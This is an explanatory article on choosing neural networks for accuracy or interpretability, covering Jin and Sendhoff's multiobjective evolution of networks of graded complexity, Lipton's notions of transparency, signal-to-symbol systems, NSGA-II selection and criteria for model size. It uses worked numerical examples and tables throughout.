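# Accuracy versus interpretability when choosing a neural network: complexity, signals and symbols, and labels for hidden units

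## Signal-type and symbol-type representations, and the idea that complexity separates them

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small calculations, with adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the outputs fit a set of known examples. Neural networks classify medical records, forecast demand and produce text. The smallest useful ones have a handful of adjustable numbers, and large language models have many billions. Size affects two things a user may want, accuracy and interpretability. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the outputs match the true answers, and interpretability is how far a person can follow what the network computes and why. A network with more parts can fit more complex patterns, but a person has more to read to understand it.

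In 2005 Yaochu Jin, Bernhard Sendhoff and Edgar Körner proposed that as a neural network gains parts, the way it represents information shifts from discrete, nameable symbols to graded numerical signals. AI researchers had long argued over which kind of representation to use. If the proposal is right, a single training procedure can produce one network for prediction and another for understanding.

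### A small network and how training sets it

A network might have a single input, a patient's temperature, written as t degrees above 37 °C. The input feeds one hidden unit, a component between input and output that computes one number from the numbers it receives. This unit multiplies t by a weight, here 2, and adds a constant, the bias, here −2. It then applies an activation function, a fixed curve, to the sum z. Jin and Sendhoff (2008), in *Pareto-Based Multiobjective Machine Learning*, used the curve g(z) = z / (1 + |z|), which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. The result is the unit's activation. The output multiplies the activation by 0.5 and adds 0.5.

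For a temperature of 38.6 °C, t is 1.6, z is 1.2, the activation is about 0.55 and the output about 0.77. For 37.2 °C the output is about 0.19. Larger networks repeat the same steps with more inputs and more hidden units:

h = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) for each hidden unit, and y = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … for the output.

Such a network is called "feedforward" because numbers pass only from input towards output. Without the curve, any stack of layers is equivalent to one weighted sum. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter describes the curves in common use, including the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The earliest artificial neurons used a hard threshold, outputting 0 below it and 1 above it. Researchers moved to the sigmoid because training by small adjustments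 needs a smooth curve.

The temperature network has four connections, counting each bias as one, as Jin and Sendhoff do. The count rises quickly as networks grow. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), a set of lecture slides, begins with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output, which gives it ten adjustable numbers. With four hidden units and two outputs, it would have eighteen. Jin and Sendhoff allowed up to ten hidden units on a medical data set with nine inputs, and a fully connected network of that size would have 111 connections.

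Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from small random weights, compares the outputs with recorded answers and shifts the weights so as to shrink the error. Suppose a nurse wrote "fever" on the chart of the first patient above and not on the second, so that the true answers are 1 and 0. The usual error measure is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (output − true answer)²,

where N is the number of cases. Here it is the average of 0.227² and 0.192², or about 0.044.

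A network can have a low error on its training data and still do badly on new patients. A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of particular cases, such as one nurse's habit of rounding up. To detect overfitting, researchers hold some cases back as test data. When Jin and Sendhoff studied performance on unseen data, they divided 699 breast cancer cases into 525 for training and 174 for testing. Where data are plentiful, they recommend a three-way split, with one part for training, one for choosing among the trained models and one for estimating how well the chosen model will do.

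Model selection is the choice of which model to use. Jin and Sendhoff observe that users often make this choice only once, by intuition, before any training. They propose training a model family, a set of models of the same form that differ in size, connections and weights, and choosing afterwards.

Complexity can be measured in several ways. Jin and Sendhoff mention the number of connections, the number of hidden units, the sum of the squared weights and the sum of their absolute values. These measures can rank networks differently. The temperature network has four connections and a sum of squared weights of 8.5 (biases included). Doubling the hidden unit's weight and bias raises that sum to 32.5 but doesn't change the number of connections.

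### What a person can follow

Interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no standard formulas. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the term. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information about a model's outputs without necessarily revealing the mechanism. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the procedure that trained it.

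Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can run it in their head or on paper. In the strict version, someone with the input and the weights must be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The temperature network meets this standard, since it takes a minute with a pencil. People may disagree about what is "reasonable", but Lipton points out that human capacity is limited enough for the disagreement to span only a few orders of magnitude. A model with a billion weights would fail under any interpretation. Decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, complicate the definition because a full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one patient's case needs only ten of them. Lipton therefore allows two versions of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

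Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A weight in a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, might stand for the strength of an association. Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity, but the weight looks equally meaningful in both cases.

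Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, training provably settles on a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for modern deep learning, and added that humans have none of these kinds of transparency either.

Once the three notions are separated, it is hard to defend the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not as a general claim. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable, and one with elaborately preprocessed inputs is no longer decomposable, because its weights attach to quantities that are hard to describe. Lipton notes that linear models often need such inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work from raw or lightly processed data. Lipton also argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could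 be less transparent than a compact neural network.

If simulatability depends more on size than on form, making a neural network smaller can make it simulatable. This does not as easily make it decomposable. A network with six inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through on paper, yet each hidden unit may blend all six inputs into a number that corresponds to nothing a doctor would recognise.

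Researchers still use Lipton's terms, but not always as Lipton defined them. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort models by the same three headings and limit the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable. But they apply "algorithmic transparency" to the calculation that leads from input to output, while Lipton applied it to the learning algorithm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures simulatability as the gain in accuracy when a stand-in model, trained to predict another model's outputs, receives explanations along with the inputs. An explanation can score well even if no person could carry out the original model's calculations, so this score does not measure simulatability in Lipton's sense.

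### A reading and a word

When a thermometer shows 38.6 °C and a doctor writes "fever", the reading is a signal and the word is a symbol. The reading is a graded number that can change by a tenth of a degree, so it distinguishes 38.6 from 39.4. The word "fever" covers both temperatures, but if the doctor sets the threshold at 38, it applies to 38.1 and not to 37.9. The word loses detail, but the doctor can use it in a rule, such as "if fever and cough, then test for influenza", and a colleague can use it without seeing the thermometer.

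The contrast is sharper inside a neural network than in the thermometer example. A thermometer reading is a single number with a known meaning, whereas a signal-type representation in a network usually spreads information over many units, none of which need correspond to temperature or anything else with a name. A symbol-type representation consists of discrete, named items that combine in rules. Kurfess, a computer scientist, writes that AI programs that store statements as symbols and apply rules of inference to them work reasonably well where experts or documents can state the knowledge outright, while statistical methods and neural networks have done better where the knowledge is implicit in large data sets.

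Engineers needed to turn signals into symbols long before 2005. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes two programs, HASP and its successor SIAP, that interpreted underwater sound for the US military. Hydrophones picked up the noise of propellers, shafts and engines, which appears as lines on a chart of frequency against time. The programs grouped line segments into lines, lines into sets of harmonics, harmonics into sources such as a propeller, and sources into vessels with a class, a position and a course. They used rules to move from one level to the next. One rule applied when a new segment matched an earlier line whose source had fallen silent less than 30 minutes before. The program then assigned the segment to the earlier line and inferred, with confidence 0.5, that it had picked up the same source again.

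The symbols in this system still had some numbers attached. In one sample output, a vessel's possible classes were "Cherry" (weight 8.4), "Iris" (6.9), "Tulip" (6.2) and "Poppy" (4.8). The boundary between signals and symbols was also unclear at the lowest level of the system. In HASP, people turned the raw chart into described line segments, and only SIAP automated that step. Nii and colleagues mention that purists would reserve "signal" for the digitised voltages from the sensor, but dismiss the objection as hair-splitting because human analysts never look at the voltages either.

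The MITRE Corporation tested SIAP against two expert sonar analysts between December 1976 and March 1978. On a restricted ocean scene, its results were comparable to an expert's. On a task that combined several hydrophone arrays, it did as well as one analyst and better than the other. In a third test, which included the automated first step, SIAP described the scene much as the analysts did but reported significantly more vessels. Nii and colleagues traced the extra detections to the signal-processing program their sponsor had required, which split single wide lines into several narrow ones. The program also smoothed away clues that HASP had relied on. They largely fixed the false detections by adding rules, but the episode illustrates how hard it is to use symbols to recover detail lost at the signal stage.

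Later systems kept signal and symbol processing in separate parts. In the system described by Hendler and Dickens (1991) in *Integrating Neural Network and Expert Reasoning*, a neural network classified signals, and an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists) reasoned about how those signals developed over time. A pattern matcher between the two supplied the "signal to symbol" mapping. Bajcsy and Košecká (1995), in *The Problem of Signal and Symbol Integration*, studied the same problem in teams of mobile robots, where sensing, reasoning and control each divide a continuous world into discrete states differently. Meanwhile, philosophers and psychologists disputed whether networks could do without symbols. According to *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013), Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that a network cannot behave systematically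 unless it implements a symbol system.

### The thesis of 2005

HASP/SIAP had converted a signal into symbols step by step, using vocabulary that experts supplied in advance. In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Simultaneous Generation of Signal-Type and Symbol-Type Representations*, Jin, Sendhoff and Körner (2005) instead proposed generating many networks of different sizes. They argued that one main difference between the two types of representation is complexity, with signal-type representations being more complex ("fine") models and symbol-type representations being simpler ("coarse") ones. A population of networks that covers a spectrum of complexity should therefore contain both types.

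They generated the population with an evolutionary multi-objective algorithm, which varies a set of candidates over many rounds, keeps the better ones and optimizes for more than one goal at a time. Their example was a standard breast cancer diagnosis problem. They wanted both types of representation because the human brain may contain both, and because symbol-type representations often help people gain insight into a system they do not yet understand.

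They also conceded that the simpler networks, though symbol-type in quality, need some post-processing to give a fully symbolic representation. The temperature network is about as small as a network can be, but its output is still a graded number, 0.77 at 38.6 °C and 0.87 at 39.4 °C. To get a rule, someone has to choose a cut-off, say 0.5, and work out which temperature produces it. The output is 0.5 when z is 0, which happens when t is 1, at 38 °C. The rule is then "if the temperature is at least 38 °C, then fever". The algebra is short because the network is small, and Jin and Sendhoff later derive breast cancer rules from their simplest networks in much the same way. A network with ten hidden units and nine inputs usually has no such short solution.

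The thesis that complexity separates signals from symbols seems too strong in one respect, since having few parts and being discrete are different properties. Changing the hidden unit's weight and bias in the temperature network to 200 and −200 makes the output about 0.02 at 37.9 °C and 0.98 at 38.1 °C, so the network behaves almost like a yes-or-no switch. It still has four connections, but its sum of squared weights has risen from 8.5 to about 80,000, so by that measure the more symbol-like network is much more complex. A list of ten thousand if-then rules is also very complex, though wholly symbolic, and Lipton thought that this kind of model could be less transparent than a compact network.

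The idea still holds as a claim about how easily people can read a network. Jin and Sendhoff wrote in 2008, citing the earlier paper, that interpretability depends strongly on complexity and that a less complex model is generally easier to understand. In their experiments, they measured complexity by the number of connections. This measure suits the claim better than the size of the weights, because every connection is one more thing for a person to follow.

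Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) later treated a related idea more formally in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They split the quality of an explanation into its faithfulness to the model and its complexity, and derive a condition under which compressing a model's structure guarantees more concise explanations that suit human readers better. Their method restructures a model into simpler parts without altering its function, whereas the networks in a graded population are not guaranteed to compute the same function. A network with four connections and one with forty are separate models that may give different outputs for the same patient, so a rule from the smaller one describes the larger one only to the extent that their outputs agree.

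The usefulness of the 2005 thesis therefore depends on questions it does not settle. Someone who picks the small network for its readability needs to know how much accuracy they lose, and on which cases. It is also uncertain whether a single family of networks can serve both uses, or whether readable rules are better sought in a different kind of model. And a network in the middle of the range, too large to turn into a one-line rule, may still contain hidden units that seem to stand for something, such as a unit whose activation rises and falls with fever. This raises the question of what evidence would justify labeling that unit "fever".

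## Training a range of networks from simple to complex

Training a range of networks from simple to complex first requires choosing a measure of complexity. Training penalizes only what the measure counts, so a poor measure can produce networks that score as simple but are still hard to interpret.

### What to count

The temperature network's weights and biases are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, so its sum of absolute weights, which ignores minus signs, is 5. The table compares this network with four others, again counting each bias as a connection.

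| Network | Connections | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature network | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 5 |
| The same network, reading degrees Fahrenheit | 4 | 1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| One hidden unit that reads nine inputs, all weights 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Two hidden units that read one input each, all weights 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Ten hidden units that each read nine inputs, all weights 0.04 | 111 | 10 | 0.18 | 4.4 |

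The last network is simpler than the temperature network by both sums, even though it has 111 connections. Each of its weights adds almost nothing to either sum, but a person following the calculation would have to keep track of all of them. The sums also depend on the units of the inputs. If the nurse records temperature as degrees Fahrenheit above 98.6, the first weight has to fall from 2 to 1.11 to give the same outputs, which lowers both sums.

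If we count hidden units, the third network is simpler than the fourth. A doctor would probably disagree, since a unit that uses only temperature is easier to describe than one that combines nine measurements. Counting connections ranks the fourth network as simpler, which is more sensible. But a connection with a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a weight of 5, even if removing the weaker one would change no diagnosis. The count also ignores precision, although a weight of 2 is easier to use on paper than a weight of 2.0371.

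Description length is the number of bits needed to write the network down in an agreed code. It reflects the precision of the weights, since a round number takes fewer bits than a long decimal. The minimum description length principle is to choose the network that minimises this length plus the number of bits needed to record the data given the network's predictions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) compares this principle with the usual penalties on absolute weights (L1) and squared weights (L2). In one comparison, the network trained with the L1 penalty had a sum of absolute weights of about 28, against 49 for the reference solution, but its description length was 1,491, about 1.7 times the reference's 870. Description length depends on the code, however, and a network with a short description may still be hard for a person to understand.

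The choice of measure also limits the choice of training method. Ordinary training follows the slope of the error, but a count of connections has no useful slope, because a slightly smaller weight is still one connection. The sum of absolute weights has a useful slope, which pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight, and so tends to remove connections altogether. The pull from the sum of squares weakens as a weight shrinks, so this penalty tends to leave many small weights. Jin and Sendhoff report that the difference largely disappears when an evolutionary algorithm does the training, and that penalising squared weights then also reduces a network's complexity efficiently. This is probably because evolution can delete a connection outright.

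### One weighted score or two objectives

The usual way to control complexity is to add it to the error. Jin and Sendhoff write the weighted objective as

f = E + λΩ,

where E is the error, Ω is the complexity, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that the user sets. A larger λ makes each connection more expensive. Suppose that seven networks have the following sizes and errors. The last three columns give f for three values of λ, with the lowest score in each column in bold.

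| Network | Connections | MSE | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.20 | 0.204 | 0.24 | **0.32** |
| B | 8 | 0.14 | 0.148 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| C | 12 | 0.05 | 0.062 | **0.17** | 0.41 |
| D | 20 | 0.04 | **0.060** | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| E | 10 | 0.16 | 0.170 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| F | 16 | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| G | 18 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Each value of λ yields one network, so anyone who wants several has to train again with different values. It is hard to know in advance which value matches a preference such as "readable, but not much worse than the best".

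No value of λ ranks network B first, because B beats A only if λ is below 0.015 and beats C only if λ is above 0.0225. On a chart of error against connections, B lies slightly above the straight line from A to C, and minimizing a weighted sum of the two can't select a point above that line. Yet B may be what a user wants if eight connections are about as many as they can turn into a rule.

The Pareto approach keeps the two objectives separate. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. B dominates E because it has fewer connections (8 against 10) and a lower error (0.14 against 0.16). C dominates F and G, and F also dominates G. No network in the list dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always means giving up either accuracy or simplicity.

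Jin and Sendhoff criticize the weighted sum for three reasons. It requires a λ that is hard to choose, it returns a single model that gives little insight into the problem, and it may miss the desired model even when λ is well chosen. They accept that changing λ during the search partly solves the last problem. They also concede that users of the Pareto approach still have to pick a network from the front, though they can look at the alternatives first. They add that a second objective may help the search escape from local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Some experiments supported this, but Jin and Sendhoff knew of no rigorous proof.

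A different single score can also select B. The Tchebycheff method scores a network by its largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum. Rescaling both objectives so that the best value on the front is 0 and the worst is 1 gives B a shortfall of 0.25 on connections and 0.625 on error. With a weight of 0.7 on connections and 0.3 on error, B's weighted shortfalls are 0.175 and 0.1875, so its score is about 0.19. A scores 0.30, C scores 0.35 and D scores 0.70, so the method selects B, which has the lowest score.

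*SparseST* (2025), a paper on prediction from data that vary over space and time, reports that researchers rarely use this score in gradient-based training. The score takes the larger of two numbers, so its slope is undefined where the two are equal. *SparseST* uses a smoothed version that works with standard training methods. This removes one objection to single scores, but each setting of the weights still corresponds to one compromise.

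### Evolving the networks

Jin and Sendhoff used an evolutionary algorithm with two objectives, the mean squared error on the training data and the number of connections. They stored every network as a connection matrix, which records which connections exist, and a weight matrix, which records their strengths. Inputs and outputs count as units, and a network with M units has matrices with M rows and M + 1 columns, the last column being for biases. For the temperature network, the two matrices combined look like this, with weights in brackets:

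| | From input | From hidden unit | From output | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To input** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To hidden unit** | 1 (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 (−2) |
| **To output** | 0 | 1 (0.5) | 0 | 1 (0.5) |

The number of ones is the network's complexity. Networks could have at most ten hidden units, and their weights started between −0.2 and 0.2.

In each round, random mutations alter copies of the existing networks. A mutation can insert or delete a hidden unit, add or remove a connection, or add normally distributed noise to the weights. Jin and Sendhoff used only mutations, whereas many evolutionary algorithms also combine parts of two parents.

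A newly mutated network usually has poorly adjusted weights, so evaluating it immediately would underrate its structure. Jin and Sendhoff therefore gave each one a period of "lifetime learning" with a version of Rprop, a training method that uses the direction of the slope but not its steepness. Each weight has its own step size, which grows when the slope points the same way twice in a row and shrinks when the slope reverses.

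For example, suppose the best value of a weight is 1.25, its current value is 1.0 and its step size is 0.1. Steps grow by a factor of 1.2 and shrink by a factor of 0.5. The weight moves to 1.1, then by 0.12 to 1.22, then by 0.144 to 1.364, which is too far. The slope reverses, so the step halves to 0.072. The original Rprop undoes the last move whenever the slope reverses. The improved version that Jin and Sendhoff used undoes it only if the error has also risen. The error has risen here, so the weight goes back to 1.22.

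Rprop reduces only the error. It leaves the connections alone, so the number of connections changes only through mutation.

After lifetime learning, the algorithm writes the tuned weights back into the weight matrix, and the network's offspring inherit them. Researchers call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits acquired during life. The alternative relies on the Baldwin effect, in which learning affects which networks survive, but offspring start from the weights their parent had before learning. Jin, Sendhoff and Körner compared the two on two benchmark problems in 2006, and Lamarckian inheritance did better. This is unsurprising for a fixed data set, since an offspring that differs from its parent by one connection can keep most of what the parent learned.

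### Choosing the survivors

Jin and Sendhoff took their selection procedure from NSGA-II (nondominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). The algorithm pools parents with offspring, so that a good network found early competes on equal terms with newer ones and isn't lost by accident. It then sorts the pool into successive fronts.

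Sorting the seven networks above starts with counting how many others dominate each one. The count is 0 for A, B, C and D, 1 for E (B dominates it), 1 for F (C dominates it) and 2 for G (C and F dominate it). The networks with a count of 0 get rank 1. Setting them aside lowers the counts of the networks they dominate, so E and F fall to 0 and get rank 2, while G falls to 1. Setting F aside then lowers G to 0, so G gets rank 3.

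Sorting with these counts is much faster than rebuilding each front from scratch. With M objectives and N networks, the worst-case work grows as MN² instead of MN³. For two objectives and 100 networks, that is roughly 20,000 comparisons instead of two million.

B and C have the same rank, so NSGA-II chooses between them by crowding distance, which is larger when a network's neighbours on the front are farther away. It prefers the network with the larger distance, which keeps the population from clustering at one size. To calculate the distance, Deb and colleagues take the gap between a network's two neighbours on each objective, divide it by the full range of that objective, and add the results. Networks at the ends of the front get an infinite distance, so NSGA-II always prefers A and D to the networks between them on the front.

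The neighbours of C are B and D. They differ by 12 connections, out of a range of 16, and by 0.10 in error, out of a range of 0.16. The crowding distance of C is therefore

12/16 + 0.10/0.16 = 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375.

The neighbours of B are A and C, which gives 8/16 + 0.15/0.16, or about 1.44. B wins the tie.

The formula Jin and Sendhoff printed leaves out the division by the range. Without it, C gets 12 + 0.10 = 12.10 and B gets 8 + 0.15 = 8.15, so C ranks above B instead. A difference of one connection then outweighs any difference in error between these networks, and the rule spreads the population almost entirely by size. This is acceptable for a user who wants a network of every size, but one who wants an even spread of accuracy would need the original formula.

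Jin and Sendhoff choose which networks reproduce by drawing two at random and taking the one with the better rank, or the one with the larger crowding distance if the ranks are equal. They repeat the draw until they have enough offspring. A typical run on the breast cancer data ended with a front of 41 networks. The same method gave 37 for a diabetes data set and 20 for an iris flower data set. Jin and Sendhoff call these networks Pareto-optimal "loosely", because the true front is unknown and a longer search might have found a network that dominates some of them.

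### Larger networks

This way of storing and searching networks suits small ones. A network with nine inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 20 units, and each of its matrices has 20 × 21 = 420 entries. A network with a million units would need matrices with about a trillion entries each, most of them zero. Mutations that add or remove single units or connections would also take a very long time to change the size of such a network noticeably. Training probably takes the most computing time, because every offspring must be trained separately. A population of 100 that evolves for 500 rounds requires 50,000 training runs.

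Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small set of weights across the whole picture. *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Prellberg and Kramer, 2018) showed that an evolutionary search over designs for these networks takes less training time if offspring inherit learned weights, though the search still has to train many candidates.

It takes less computation to get a range of sizes by returning to the weighted objective and training the same design several times, each time with a stronger penalty. Ten values of λ require ten training runs. As with the seven networks, several values may lead to nearly the same model, and some compromises may never appear.

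Pruning starts from a large network and removes connections during or after training, usually those with the smallest weights, while the remaining weights adjust. Stopping at different points gives networks of different sizes. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. Weight-sparse transformers, language models with very few nonzero weights, use the same idea. It may be easier to compare what successive pruned networks compute than what separately trained networks compute, because the pruned networks share most of their training history.

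Multi-objective gradient methods calculate a separate slope for each objective and use these slopes to find a step that improves all of them. Suppose a network has two weights, the first positive and the second negative. The error falls fastest in the direction (4, 1), which raises the first weight by four units for every unit it raises the second. The sum of absolute weights falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1), which brings both weights closer to zero. Adding the two directions gives (3, 2), but a step that way increases the sum of absolute weights because the first weight moves away from zero by more than the second moves toward it.

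The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead takes the shortest weighted average of the two directions, which here is 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1). A small step in this direction leaves the first weight unchanged and raises the second, which reduces both the error and the sum. The method stops at a single compromise when no direction improves both objectives, and the user has little control over which compromise that is.

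*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) surveys methods that return a single model, methods that return a finite set, and methods that represent an infinite set of compromises, for instance by training one network that takes the user's preference as an extra input. Only the last two give the user a range of models to choose from. According to the survey, applying multi-objective methods to deep networks takes a lot of computation, and the optimization can be unstable.

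*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) tests priority-constrained descent, a method that ranks objectives by importance. One test used DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 121 layers. The unpruned network takes up 27.6 megabytes and needs 1.82 billion arithmetic operations to classify an image. At 80% sparsity, the new method, the weighted sum, MGDA and four other methods all produced networks of about 5.7 megabytes, but the new method's network needed 0.40 billion operations and the others needed 0.20 to 0.22 billion. Networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ by a factor of two in the number of operations they need, so the choice of complexity measure still matters at this scale.

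These methods mostly aim to make networks smaller and faster, and a large network can shrink a great deal without becoming readable. At 99% sparsity, DenseNet-121 took up about half a megabyte. If each weight occupies four bytes, that is more than 100,000 numbers, too many for anyone to follow on paper. By comparison, Jin and Sendhoff's smallest networks have fewer than ten connections.

### Evolving curves and rules

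NSGA-II is still used for models with short descriptions. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) applies it to models that add up one curve per input. A person can inspect each curve separately, for example to see how a predicted house price changes with the age of the building. The search varies which curves the model contains and how flexible they are, and it minimises both the prediction error and a penalty that favours fewer and simpler parts. Such a model has far fewer design choices than a neural network has connections, so an evolutionary search can cover them with a reasonable amount of computation.

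*Exploring Multi-objective Approaches for Rule Generation in Rule-based Machine Learning* (Von Proeck, Wurth and colleagues, 2026) compares a weighted score with NSGA-II in SupRB, a system that uses rules to predict numbers. Each rule covers a range of values on every input and predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. SupRB alternates between discovering rules and building a model from the best subset of them. The original discovery step scores each rule by a weighted combination of its error and the volume of input space it covers. The NSGA-II version keeps error as one objective and tries five alternatives for the other, including volume and novelty. Novelty measures how much the training examples a rule covers differ from those that similar rules cover.

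Using volume exposed a weakness of dominance, because a rule that covers everything but predicts badly stays on the front when no other rule covers as much. Jin and Sendhoff had noticed the same problem in their networks, where the simplest networks on the front can have very large errors. In SupRB the damage was smaller than von Proeck and colleagues expected, because the composing step left out the useless rules.

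Von Proeck and colleagues tested both versions on four data sets, running each version 64 times on each. On three of them (power plant output, the cooling needs of buildings and the strength of concrete), the NSGA-II versions had errors similar to the original's and generally used fewer rules. On the fourth, noise from aircraft wings, the original had a lower error but typically needed 40 to 48 rules, while the versions with novelty or volume needed 18 to 24. The original's error was lower than the novelty version's by about 0.08 standard deviations, which they consider statistically significant but possibly unimportant in practice.

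The evidence for the Pareto approach is weaker than the rule counts suggest. Von Proeck and colleagues tuned the settings of every version, including the weight in the original's score, to minimize error alone. They suspect that this pushed the original towards many narrow, accurate rules, and a weight chosen with the number of rules in mind might have reduced the difference. The errors were also measured on the training data, so some of the original's advantage on wing noise may be overfitting. No version was clearly the best overall, although novelty was the most likely to give the smallest model.

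## Choosing one network for prediction and another for insight

Which of the 41 networks on the front is best depends on what the user wants it for. For prediction, the best network is the one that will make the smallest errors on new cases, however many connections it has. For insight, the user needs a network they can understand, provided it is accurate enough to be worth understanding.

### Estimating the error on new cases

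The direct way to choose a network for prediction is to measure every network's error on validation data, which are cases kept out of training, and take the network with the lowest. Training error is unsuitable because along a front it always falls as the number of connections grows. The lowest validation error will slightly understate that network's true error, since the best of 41 noisy measurements is probably due in part to luck. This is why the three-way split that Jin and Sendhoff recommend also sets aside test data. Small validation sets also make networks harder to compare. If a network's true accuracy is 96%, its measured accuracy on 174 cases has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

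Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. With 699 cases, the user makes ten groups of about 70, trains on nine of them, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The average of the ten errors is the estimate. This takes ten times as much training, and an evolutionary search returns a different front each time. The user can therefore use the result to decide how many connections to allow, but still has to train a final network of that size on all the data.

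The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) need no held-out cases. They add a charge for each adjustable number to a measure of training error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then, apart from a constant,

AIC = N ln(MSE) + 2k and BIC = N ln(MSE) + k ln N,

where N is the number of training cases, k is the number of adjustable numbers and ln is the natural logarithm. The model with the lowest score wins. Both criteria resemble the weighted score E + λΩ, except that a formula sets the price of a connection. AIC estimates how well a model will predict, and BIC approximates how probable the model is given the data. BIC charges more per connection whenever there are at least eight cases.

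The table applies both of them to the four networks on the example front from the previous section, assuming their errors come from 100 training cases. The last column gives the fall in error per added connection.

| Network | Connections | MSE | AIC | BIC | Gain per added connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.20 | −152.9 | −142.5 | – |
| B | 8 | 0.14 | −180.6 | −159.8 | 0.015 |
| C | 12 | 0.05 | −275.6 | **−244.3** | 0.0225 |
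| D | 20 | 0.04 | **−281.9** | −229.8 | 0.00125 |

AIC selects D and BIC selects C. Neither result is very reliable, because the theory behind both criteria assumes that the data determine every parameter, which is often untrue of neural networks. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their weights gives a different set of weights but exactly the same outputs.

### Gain per added connection

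Jin and Sendhoff propose reading the right size off the front itself. They argue that a network's complexity should match that of the data, and they look for the match with the normalized performance gain,

NPG = (MSE of the simpler network − MSE of the more complex one) / (number of added connections).

They expect a large gain while the network is simpler than the data, and a gain near zero once the two are equally complex. In the table, the gain rises before it falls, so a user has to look for the drop after the peak. That drop comes between C and D, which favours C.

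On the breast cancer data, the smallest network has three connections and uses none of the nine inputs. It always outputs the mean of the training answers, so its error is their variance. The data set contains 458 benign cases, coded 1, and 241 malignant ones, coded 0, which gives a variance of 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.226. The network with four connections lowers the error by 0.175, to 0.051, and the one with five lowers it by only another 0.022, to 0.029. Error can't fall below zero, so between five and twelve connections the average gain per added connection can't exceed about 0.004.

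Those errors come from networks trained on all 699 cases. To choose a network for prediction, Jin and Sendhoff trained on 525 cases and plotted two independent runs. The gain fell to zero between 12 and 14 connections, and above 17 connections the two runs began to differ in training error. They therefore recommended 12 to 17 connections.

Evolution and training both involve chance, so separate runs can end with different errors. As long as extra connections capture a real pattern, the errors should be similar. If they diverge, the outcome depends partly on luck, which suggests that the network has more freedom than the data can constrain. In ten further runs on each data set, the test error was well controlled where the training errors agreed.

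Jin and Sendhoff recommend 8 to 10 connections for the diabetes data and 16 to 18 for the iris data. They don't seem to combine the two signs consistently. The breast cancer range starts where the gain reaches zero and ends where the runs diverge. For diabetes, the gain first reaches zero at around 10 connections and the runs diverge after 13, so the same rule would give 10 to 13. Someone with a new data set would have to use judgement. The iris test set has only 30 flowers, so misclassifying one changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

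Jin and Sendhoff call the method empirical and say it needs to be tested on more problems. They also find it hard to pick a single network with it, and suggest combining several networks from the recommended range into an ensemble.

A comparison with two other pairs of objectives gives some support to using the number of connections as the second objective. One pair was the errors on two halves of the training data, and the other was accuracy and how much the networks' outputs differed from each other. Both pairs tended to produce overfitted networks, and their results varied between runs along the whole front. With the number of connections, the results were stable as long as the networks were small.

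### When larger networks predict better again

The gain method assumes that a network more complex than its data will overfit. The usual justification splits the expected squared error on new cases into squared bias, variance, and noise that no model could predict. Bias is the systematic error of a model that is too simple. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the model were trained on a different sample. Adding connections should lower the bias and raise the variance, so test error should fall and then rise.

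Large networks can depart from this pattern. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. The phenomenon became widely known in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to at least 1989 in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson shows it in an 18-layer image classifier as its layers get wider, and in a simple linear model.

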